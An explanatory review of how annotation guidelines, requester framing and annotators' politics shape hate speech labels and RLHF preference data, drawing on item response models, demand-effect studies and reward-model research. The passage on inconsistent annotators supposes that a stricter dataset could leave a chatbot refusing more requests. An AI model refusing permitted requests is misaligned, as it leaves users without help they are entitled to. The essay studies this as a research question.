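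Joseph and colleagues built ConStance to separate the effect of context from that of individual annotators, but it does not model interactions between the two. It assumes that each annotator's pattern of errors is the same in every context. If conservatives misread a tweet only when they saw the writer's party, the model would have to spread that error over all the contexts or attribute it to the context itself. Joseph and colleagues leave the interplay between task design and annotators' characteristics to future work. ConStance also assumes that every item has one true label, which is reasonable for a Twitter user's choice of candidate but much less so for whether a post is hateful.

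### Item response models

Item response theory is a family of models that psychologists developed for tests, where a student's answer depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied such a model to hate speech labels. Their corpus contains 50,070 social media comments and the work of 11,143 annotators, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the same data. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as respect, insult, violence and genocide. The model describes the choice between neighbouring ratings, for example "agree" (k − 1) and "strongly agree" (k):

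log [ P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1) ] = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment and δ is the difficulty of the question. Few comments promote genocide, so the genocide question is difficult, and only a very hateful comment gets a high rating on it. The annotator's severity is α, and a high severity means that the annotator is reluctant to give high ratings. The height of the step from one rating to the next is τ. If θ − δ − τ is 1, an annotator with a severity of 0 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher rating as the lower one, while an annotator with a severity of 1 is equally likely to choose either.

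Unlike a comparison of averages, the model can compare annotators fairly even if they rated different comments. Someone who received mostly vile comments will give many high ratings, but the model takes the comments into account when estimating severity. This works only if the sets of comments overlap enough to put all annotators on one scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the corpus, reports a reliability of 94% both for the comments' hate scores and for the differences in severity between annotators.

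Sachdeva and colleagues found that, at a given level of estimated hatefulness, annotators tended to give higher ratings to comments targeting their own racial group. They call this "annotator identity sensitivity" rather than "bias" because they don't think there is a correct label for annotators to deviate from. Their finding is good evidence that identity affects ratings in this corpus. But the estimated hatefulness comes from the annotators' own ratings, so it reflects the pool's standards and can't be used to check those standards independently.

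Since everyone answered the same ten questions, the analysis can't measure the effect of the instructions. If the definitions shown to annotators raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.5 for every comment, a model in which each comment is 0.5 more hateful would fit the data just as well. The difficulty scores compare questions within one questionnaire, so they can't reveal the effect of presenting it differently. High reliability shows only that the data distinguish strict annotators from lenient ones under the instructions they all received.

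To measure the effect of the instructions, a requester could randomly assign annotators to two versions of the questionnaire, have both sets of annotators rate some of the same comments, and add terms to the model for the version and its interaction with the annotator's group. The estimates would still depend on the assumption that people differ only in how strict they are, not in how they understand each question. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested a similar assumption and found that patterns of answers to a set of hate speech questions varied with people's age and personality. The paper cautions that these patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

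One way to relax the assumption is to give each annotator several scores. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate model for each of eight social groups mentioned in the posts, so an annotator could be strict about hostility to one group and lenient about hostility to another. The score in such a model usually represents ability, but the paper assumes no correct answers, so it treats the score as a tendency to give more hate labels. If the same people had also worked under a second guideline with different examples, a researcher could check whether their leniency towards one kind of hostility persisted.

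### When annotators try to please the requester

An annotator who reads a guideline full of examples of subtle insults may guess that the requester hopes to find many of them, and mark more posts to please them. Random assignment doesn't remove this effect, because the guideline itself prompts the guess. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) illustrates the problem with a game in which people share $10 with a stranger. Suppose someone would privately choose to give $4 in either of two versions of the game. In one version they guess that the experimenter wants generosity and give $5, and in the other they guess that the experimenter wants selfishness and give nothing. The experiment appears to show an effect of $5 when the true effect is zero.

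Hiding the purpose of a study may reduce such guesses, but the researcher can't be sure it worked. De Quidt and colleagues instead tell participants what the researchers expect. In the "weak" version, some participants read that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expect them to give less. The "strong" version tells participants that they "will do us a favor" by giving more or less. If these messages influence people more than any hint in the ordinary instructions, the answer people would give without trying to please anyone should lie between the two groups' averages.

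The researchers tried this on 11 standard economics tasks, including sharing games, investments and simple repetitive work, with about 19,000 participants. About 16,000 of them came from Mechanical Turk, where many requesters also find annotators. The average answer was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the high version of the weak messages than with the low version, and 0.6 higher with the strong messages. The effect of the weak messages ranged from almost zero in unpaid repetitive work to 0.29 in a trust game.

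None of these tasks involved labelling, but the numbers can be used for a rough calculation. If annotators' individual positive rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, a range of 0.13 standard deviations is about 2 points wide and a range of 0.6 is 9 points wide. A researcher can bound the difference between two guidelines by subtracting the second's highest rate from the first's lowest, and then the second's lowest from the first's highest. The table does this for the invented rates, assuming each range is centred on the observed rate.

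| Difference | Observed | Range with weak messages | Range with strong messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines A and B, even pool | 11 points | 9 to 13 | 2 to 20 |
| Left and right under guideline B | 2 points | 0 to 4 | −7 to 11 |

The difference between the guidelines remains even with the strong messages. But a wish to please could explain the whole political gap under guideline B if it pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

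The method assumes that people move towards the stated expectation, not away from it. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this in their tasks, and the method still works if a few people defy the researcher. Defiance may be a bigger problem in political labelling. A conservative who reads that the researchers expect more posts to be hateful might mark fewer in protest. If many conservatives did this, the group's range would no longer contain its natural answer.

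A more serious difficulty is that the message can change what the task means. In the sharing game, people know what giving $4 involves regardless of what the experimenter expects. But an annotator who reads that the requester expects many hateful posts may reasonably take this as guidance on how broadly to interpret "hateful". The message would then work like an extra sentence in the guideline, and the difference between the two averages would measure the effect of a new definition.

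Annotators' wish to please the requester is a distortion only if the labels are used as evidence of what annotators believe. A researcher measuring how far the instructions moved the labels should count it as part of the instructions' effect. De Quidt and colleagues note that in some experiments the researcher stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that people's response to that authority may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. Paid annotators work under a real authority, a requester who can reject their answers.

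Retests are especially vulnerable to demand effects, because an annotator who sees both guidelines can easily work out what the requester changed and why. De Quidt and colleagues quote a warning by Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn that these effects are likely to be stronger when the same people take part in every version.

### Comparing the size of the two effects

How much instructions affect labels relative to annotators' politics depends on which guidelines and groups of annotators are compared. In the invented table, changing the guideline moves an even pool's rate by 11 points. Changing the annotators' politics moves the rate by about as much under guideline A (10 points), but by less than a fifth as much under guideline B (2 points). If guideline B were a light edit of guideline A, the guideline effect might be close to zero, and if the groups were activists from opposing parties, the gap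 between them might be 30 points.

Real experiments involve similar choices. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues chose their four guidelines because they were available, widely cited and similar in purpose. They recruited liberals and conservatives but no moderates. These decisions make sense, but with more varied guidelines or a broader mix of annotators, the experiment could have given a different impression of whether the guidelines or the annotators matter more.

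A fairer comparison would use typical variation instead of hand-picked extremes. The researcher would estimate how much positive rates vary across the guidelines that competent requesters might write, and across the annotators a platform might supply. Variation across annotators is easy to estimate, because a study can include a thousand of them. But most experiments have only four or five versions of the guideline, which is too few to estimate how much positive rates vary across guidelines.

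Suppose the positive rates under a random sample of guidelines have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, assuming the rates are normally distributed and sampling noise in each rate is negligible.

| Number of guidelines | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 to 18.6 points |
| 5 | 3.0 to 14.4 points |
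| 30 | 4.0 to 6.7 points |

Four guidelines are too few to show whether guidelines matter very little or a great deal. By comparison, a standard deviation of 15 points measured across 1,000 annotators has an interval of about 14.4 to 15.7. Hiring more annotators makes the rate under each guideline more precise, but the spread between guidelines is still estimated from only four. The guidelines in an experiment are also rarely a random sample, so even the wide intervals from four guidelines understate the uncertainty.

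A requester can produce more versions of a guideline with little extra work by varying its parts independently. Five features with two settings each, such as a short or long definition and examples about one target group or several, combine into 32 versions. If each annotator gets one version at random, the requester can also see which feature changed the labels, which isn't possible when comparing four complete guidelines. But the 32 versions would all be based on one requester's work, so they would probably differ less than guidelines written by 32 separate teams.

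Individual differences partly cancel out in a dataset and a guideline's effect doesn't, so even good estimates of both standard deviations can mislead. If annotators' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and a requester hires 200 of them at random, with equal workloads, their differences will typically move the overall rate by about 15 / √200 ≈ 1.1 points. A guideline that raises every annotator's rate by 5 points raises the overall rate by 5 points. Annotators' politics can still shift a large dataset if the whole pool leans one way, so the makeup of the pool matters more than the spread of individual opinions.

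### What existing datasets can show

A dataset with one guideline can show at most a gap between groups of annotators, and only if it includes individual labels and information about the annotators. Of the hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only three report political leanings, so only those could show a political gap. In comparison, 33 report age and 33 report gender, which may affect which differences researchers study.

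Guidelines are also often missing. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in major natural language processing conferences and journals. It used a language model to extract the details and found the following reporting rates.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
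| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| The guideline itself | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training of annotators | 18.7% |

Papers are therefore much more likely to explain where the annotators came from than to show the instructions they read. They report annotators' political orientation even less often, and none did so for the 72 tasks that the team coded by hand to test the language model, although about a quarter of the papers dealt with subjective or social language.

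These rates are approximate. The language model's answers matched the hand-coded ones about as well as the human coders' answers matched each other, but the humans found it relatively hard to decide whether a guideline was available. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, and warn that such papers may report more than others. Researchers may have trained their annotators thoroughly without mentioning it, so a missing detail doesn't mean that they neglected it.

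The low rate of reporting on training matters even when a paper includes its guideline, because annotators also learn from feedback and rejected work. Wang and colleagues found that 69 of the 135 datasets they reviewed give no clear account of quality checks. Someone who reuses the published guideline with new annotators may get different labels because the original annotators also received corrections that nobody recorded.

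Reporting has improved since 2018 but levelled off after 2022, when the field introduced a checklist for responsible research. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a large immediate improvement. Papers that use annotators to evaluate a model's output have become much more common, and they report less than papers that create a dataset.

Comparing two published datasets can't fill these gaps. Datasets with different guidelines usually also differ in their posts, platform, year and annotators, and a regression can't separate the effects of differences that always occur together. Sachdeva and colleagues add that annotators may interpret the same question differently at another time, so even an identical guideline may not be applied in the same way.

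Researchers can still put a limit on how much the annotators' politics could explain. If the posts are the same, changing the political makeup of a pool can't move the positive rate by more than the change in shares multiplied by the gap between the groups' positive rates. The largest gaps that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found between their groups were around 15 points. If the political gap were that large in another dataset, moving from an 80% left-leaning pool to an even one would change the rate by 4.5 points, far less than the 14 points in the invented example. The 15-point gap may be too small for hate speech, since hateful posts may divide liberals and conservatives more than that study's arguments about cloning or the minimum wage do.

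If the original posts and guideline are available, a researcher can relabel a sample and replace the borrowed number with a measured one. Suppose each political group gives 200 posts six labels per post under the original guideline and six under a rewritten one. That would require 4,800 labels, or 1,200 for each combination of group and guideline. Doubling the number of labels per post would roughly allow for annotators' personal habits. The researcher could then calculate how much the new guideline changes the rate in each group, whoever the original annotators were.

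## What annotators' choices record when chatbots are trained on them

In RLHF, annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt rather than judge whether a post is hateful. The developer trains a reward model to predict which answer annotators would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from that model. A lean in these comparisons could come from the annotators' values or from the requester's framing, as it could in hate speech labels. But nobody can tell whether the framing has distorted the comparisons without first deciding whose judgement they are supposed to record.

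### Three roles for annotators

Coyne argues that annotators in RLHF can have three different roles, and that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

| Role | What the annotator's answer does | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Applies the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to decide | "Which best fits company policy?" |
| Evidence | Helps the designers find out a fact, or what a community believes | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" |
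| Authority | Decides how the system should behave, on behalf of the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |

Suppose a company hires a politically representative panel to review a chatbot's answers about taxes, and the panel marks 40% of them as too partisan. The company then adds a rule that an answer isn't partisan if it cites official figures, and the rate falls to 25%. How to interpret this 15-point drop depends on the panel's job. If the panel is there to apply the company's judgement, the instruction has worked, because the annotators now follow a rule they would not have applied on their own. But if the panel is supposed to decide on the public's behalf, the company has biased the result by deciding part of the question in advance.

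When annotators' choices serve as evidence, the effect of the new rule depends on what the company wants to find out. The rule would spoil a measurement of what the public considers partisan. But if annotators were checking a medicine dose, a clearer instruction might help them get the right answer.

For annotators to have authority, Coyne requires that they be a random or representative selection of the population and that the company agree to be bound by their decisions. Ordinary crowd work meets neither condition. Coyne places InstructGPT in the extension role because OpenAI screened labellers for agreement with its researchers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as the evidence role.

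A political lean would therefore need to be investigated differently in each dataset. For InstructGPT, the natural place to start would be OpenAI's instructions and screening, whereas Anthropic's crowd workers had more room to apply their own values. On Coyne's account, an unrepresentative pool of annotators isn't a fault in the extension role, because annotators in that role represent only the designers.

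Many instructions leave unclear whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a labeller could judge this by company policy, community standards or their own view. Two annotators with identical politics might then label the same answer differently because they understood their role differently. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotator agreement in RLHF is often low, but did not test this experimentally and calls for research on how instructions affect annotators' approach.

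Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversy, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne thinks this choice needs democratic input, but a representative panel might vote to withhold a well-established fact. A developer could ask experts what the facts are and ask the panel only how the chatbot should handle elections, which is close to Coyne's general advice to split annotation into separate tasks with different roles.

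### How much written principles leave open

If annotators are supposed to extend a developer's principles, it matters how often those principles determine the answer. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured this on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In both public datasets, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer fitted each principle better, with the option of choosing neither.

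The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, with at least one favouring each answer. In the rest, the principles favoured only one answer, which the researchers call consensus, or neither. The human annotators went against the consensus in 28.9% of consensus cases in Anthropic's data. In the other dataset, they did so in 14.4% of these cases when choosing the better answer overall, 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one and 14.0% when choosing the safer one.

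Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in describing these choices as arbitrary. Anthropic's crowd workers never received the 21 principles and were free to interpret harmlessness for themselves. The "consensus" can also rest on a single principle. If GPT-4o rates one answer slightly more helpful and favours neither under the other 20 principles, an annotator's choice of the other answer because it seems safer counts as arbitrary. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because it was also the judge. The figures are better read as a measure of how far annotators' choices differed from GPT-4o's judgments of what the principles required.

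When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom. This part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, and an annotator of any party who concentrates on harm will tend to choose the answer that avoids racism over the one that protects free speech. The ranking could therefore be mistaken for proof that the annotators were on the left.

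Buyl and colleagues also tested whether models learn the annotators' priorities. They trained reward models on the human comparisons and used those reward models to train two language models. They then ranked the principles for each model and counted the pairs of principles whose order differed from the human ranking. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a figure of 14.3% means that about 30 pairs were in a different order.

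| Model | Anthropic data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models came fairly close to the human ranking, but RLHF did not bring either language model closer to it. The small increases in similarity are within the margin of error. If the same is true of commercial chatbots, annotators' political priorities might influence the reward model but not the chatbot itself.

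That conclusion would be premature, because Buyl and colleagues measured each language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two existing answers, not by examining the answers it wrote. RLHF could change how a model writes without making it a better judge of other answers. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes the related point that tests with fixed answers don't show how often a chatbot would refuse, ask for clarification or favour one principle when it writes its own reply. The two language models were also small, and one went against the consensus about two thirds of the time on Anthropic's data, so it may not have been able to do the comparison task properly.

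### Changing preferences while values stay the same

Holding annotators' values constant makes it easier to see how instructions affect their comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing 1 point per move and gaining 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of two routes. Since everyone had been taught the same scoring, any difference between groups would come from how people applied it.

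People can apply the rules in at least two ways. They can add up the points the vehicle earns in the stretch they see, or judge how good its decisions were. Suppose the goal is six moves away. In three moves, route A collects two coins but ends nine moves from the goal, while route B collects none but ends three moves from it. A earns −1 point and B earns −3, so A scores higher over the stretch. But the best possible total is now 40 points for A and 44 for B, so B reflects better decisions.

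RLHF algorithms need an assumption about which standard people use. A common formula is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is A's advantage over B. Counting points gives A an advantage of 2, so 88% of people should choose A. Judging decisions gives A an advantage of −4, so only about 2% should. An algorithm that assumes the wrong standard will draw the wrong conclusion about what people value.

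Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one standard or the other, and compared them with a control group. The table shows whether choices moved significantly towards the intended standard, and how many people were in each group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | Towards counting points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each route | Yes (39 people) | Yes (43) |
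| Taught people to calculate and use the figure | Yes (10) | Yes (10) |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | Yes (10) | No (10) |
| Changed only the question | Yes, slightly (9) | No (9) |

In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers asked the decision-making question again in a game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, and again it had no significant effect on how well people's choices matched the intended standard. In that game they also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to expected results, but this question caused a significant, unintended shift towards judging decisions.

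Training had a clearer effect than wording, though the researchers suspect that people got tired from learning to judge decisions in one game and then learning a second game. The tests of wording are weak evidence either way, because each group had nine or ten people who each made dozens of comparisons, so one person who misunderstood the question could noticeably affect the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful because the algorithm learns better when people use the standard it assumes. In most of the experiments, the algorithm recovered the scoring rules better from the influenced choices. In Coyne's terms, this is a success for the extension role. The same influence would be a problem if the choices were supposed to show how people naturally judge a route.

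Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their method to matter less for typical chatbot training, where annotators compare single answers rather than sequences of decisions. Annotators comparing political answers may still face a similar choice of standard. An annotator who reads two answers about immigration could ask which a user would find more satisfying now, or which would leave the user better informed. A developer's question could favour one of these standards without mentioning politics. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people changed their judgements when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm.

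### Annotators who contradict themselves

Some choices may not reflect any settled value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF researchers have focused too much on how to combine people's preferences and too little on whether annotators' responses are preferences at all. They examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

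One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person had no real preference to report, while the second may have thought about balance on one occasion and evasiveness on the other. They looked only at cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the examples don't show how common each kind of inconsistency is among ratings in general.

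PluriHarms comes closer to testing framing. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and one pair consists of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For such pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of the reactor request at 100 and the other at 0. The wording may have caused these differences, but no one rated the same prompt twice, so some of the inconsistency could be carelessness.

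When the researchers then removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than average also rated prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the others. A developer who filters for consistency, perhaps with no political aim, could therefore end up with a stricter dataset and a chatbot that refuses more requests. A user might blame the extra refusals on moralising annotators, when they resulted from the developer's choice of which annotators to keep.

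Part of the 18.6% is probably due to chance. If six of ten annotators call a prompt harmful and the developer removes five people at random, the majority verdict will change about 26% of the time. Random removal would not explain the 13-point difference, because it does not favour strict annotators, but arithmetic may explain part of it. Someone who rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who averages 60.

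Ideology and demographic traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were, which suggests that a developer can't fix inconsistency by excluding people of a particular party. Ideology may still have affected the ratings themselves, since a liberal and a conservative can be equally consistent and disagree about every prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

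In a supplementary survey on framing, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts with the same meaning. The survey had only 15 participants, so that is about two people, and it tested only two pairs of prompts. It adds very little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

Consistency checks also don't detect annotators who understand the question differently but each stick to their own reading. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every repeat test and still disagree about an answer to someone worried about an election. Defining "helpful" might remove the disagreement, which a researcher might otherwise attribute to the annotators' values.

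### Do chatbots get their politics from raters?

Many people complain that chatbots lean left, and some in the industry have suggested that raters are a cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that the bias he worried about most was that of the human feedback raters. Coyne cites researchers who argue that an unrepresentative pool of raters will tend to bias a chatbot's answers, especially on political topics. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't show how much of any chatbot's lean comes from raters.

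*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for the claim. It compared language models' answers to opinion poll questions with the American public's. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal and well-educated Americans than the company's earlier models did. This suggests that at least part of the shift happened after pretraining, the stage in which models learn from their initial body of text.

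A shift in a model's political leaning after pretraining isn't necessarily due to the raters' politics, because the company's guidelines, screening and choice of prompts also influence the model at that stage. Comparing the model before and after can't separate these influences.

OpenAI published part of its guidelines on political topics in February 2023. It told reviewers not to favour any political group, and said the chatbot should offer to describe different viewpoints on a controversial subject and avoid siding with a party. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot was to provide it without qualifications. A reviewer who strongly opposed fossil fuels but followed this example would therefore choose the plain argument over one with a climate warning.

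Such a guideline leaves less room for raters' politics, but the company still influences the results by deciding which subjects are controversial. If its examples treat the causes of climate change as controversial, raters will reward answers that present several viewpoints, whereas they will reward a direct statement if the examples treat the causes as settled. Some users would see a political lean in either result, and the company would have chosen between them before any rater compared two answers. The published rules show only what OpenAI asked for at the time, not how reviewers applied them.

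A political lean can also appear when the training labels have little to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using datasets that mostly concerned science and general knowledge. The models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topic. Reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences showed a similar lean.

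A rater's party has little influence on whether a statement about chemistry is true, so this result counts against the idea that raters' political opinions are needed to produce a lean. The source of the lean remains unclear. The reward models were built on pretrained language models, which may already have associated the style of accurate writing with left-leaning statements. Some of the left-leaning statements may also have matched the facts better. Raters' preferences could still add to a lean that was already there.

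Later evidence from commercial chatbots also points to causes that the companies share. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fairly similar priorities when principles conflicted. All three tended to place supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. The models come from companies in two countries, so the peculiarities of one company's raters are unlikely to explain the similarity. Overlapping pretraining text is a plausible cause, but the companies may also have hired similar people or written similar guidelines. The similarity could also depend on the test, because GPT-4o decided which answer fitted each principle.

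Some training uses no human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them. As Coyne points out, the choice of principles reflects the designers' judgement, while the model's understanding of words such as "harmful" comes largely from its pretraining text. A lean introduced at this stage can't come from raters' politics, because there are no raters. It could still come from instructions, because the written principles work much like an annotation guideline.

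A company that pays people to compare answers may not get their opinions. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI to do the work. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes a document from Cox's reporting indicating that some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

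These accounts come from a few anonymous workers and can't show how many comparisons are affected, but they complicate the idea that a chatbot inherits its raters' politics. Random choices make real preferences harder to learn, but they have no political direction. A choice copied from another chatbot may have one, and the company would record it as a person's choice.

### What an outsider would need to know

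Anyone with access to a chatbot can test how it answers political questions, and researchers can sometimes compare versions from before and after training on human feedback. To determine whether annotators' politics caused a change, they would also need the labelling guidelines, information about the annotators and the individual labels, because each missing item leaves a different explanation open.

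To tell whether annotators rejected an answer about abortion because they disliked it or because they were following a rule, a researcher needs the guidelines, any later corrections, and the replies to annotators' questions. Razeghi adds that developers can introduce judgements when they break ties or combine labels, and that nobody can recover these judgements from the final labels alone.

A company describing its annotator pool has to report the annotators' politics and which of them worked on political prompts, because it could hire equal numbers of liberals and conservatives but assign most of the political comparisons to one group. It would also have to report whom it excluded during screening.

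The individual labels matter because a majority vote hides how closely annotators were divided over an answer, such as one about gun control. If each label were linked to the annotator's politics, researchers could also see whether the division followed party lines.

Some customers may be able to ask for more information than the public can. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new guidance that requires US Department of Defense officials to include standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" in contracts for language models. Depending on a system's use and risk, officials may also ask about its training, evaluation and safeguards. Contractors must respond within 15 business days to a written notice about an answer that may break the rules.

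A notice of this kind doesn't show what caused the answer it identifies. An official who wanted to know whether raters were responsible could ask for the three kinds of record, but even complete records would usually describe only one guideline at a time. The company could go further by having two political groups of raters each compare answers under two guidelines, training a reward model on each of the four sets of comparisons, and scoring the same political answers with all four models. If it then trained a copy of the chatbot with each reward model, it could also see how much of any difference carried over to the answers users read.
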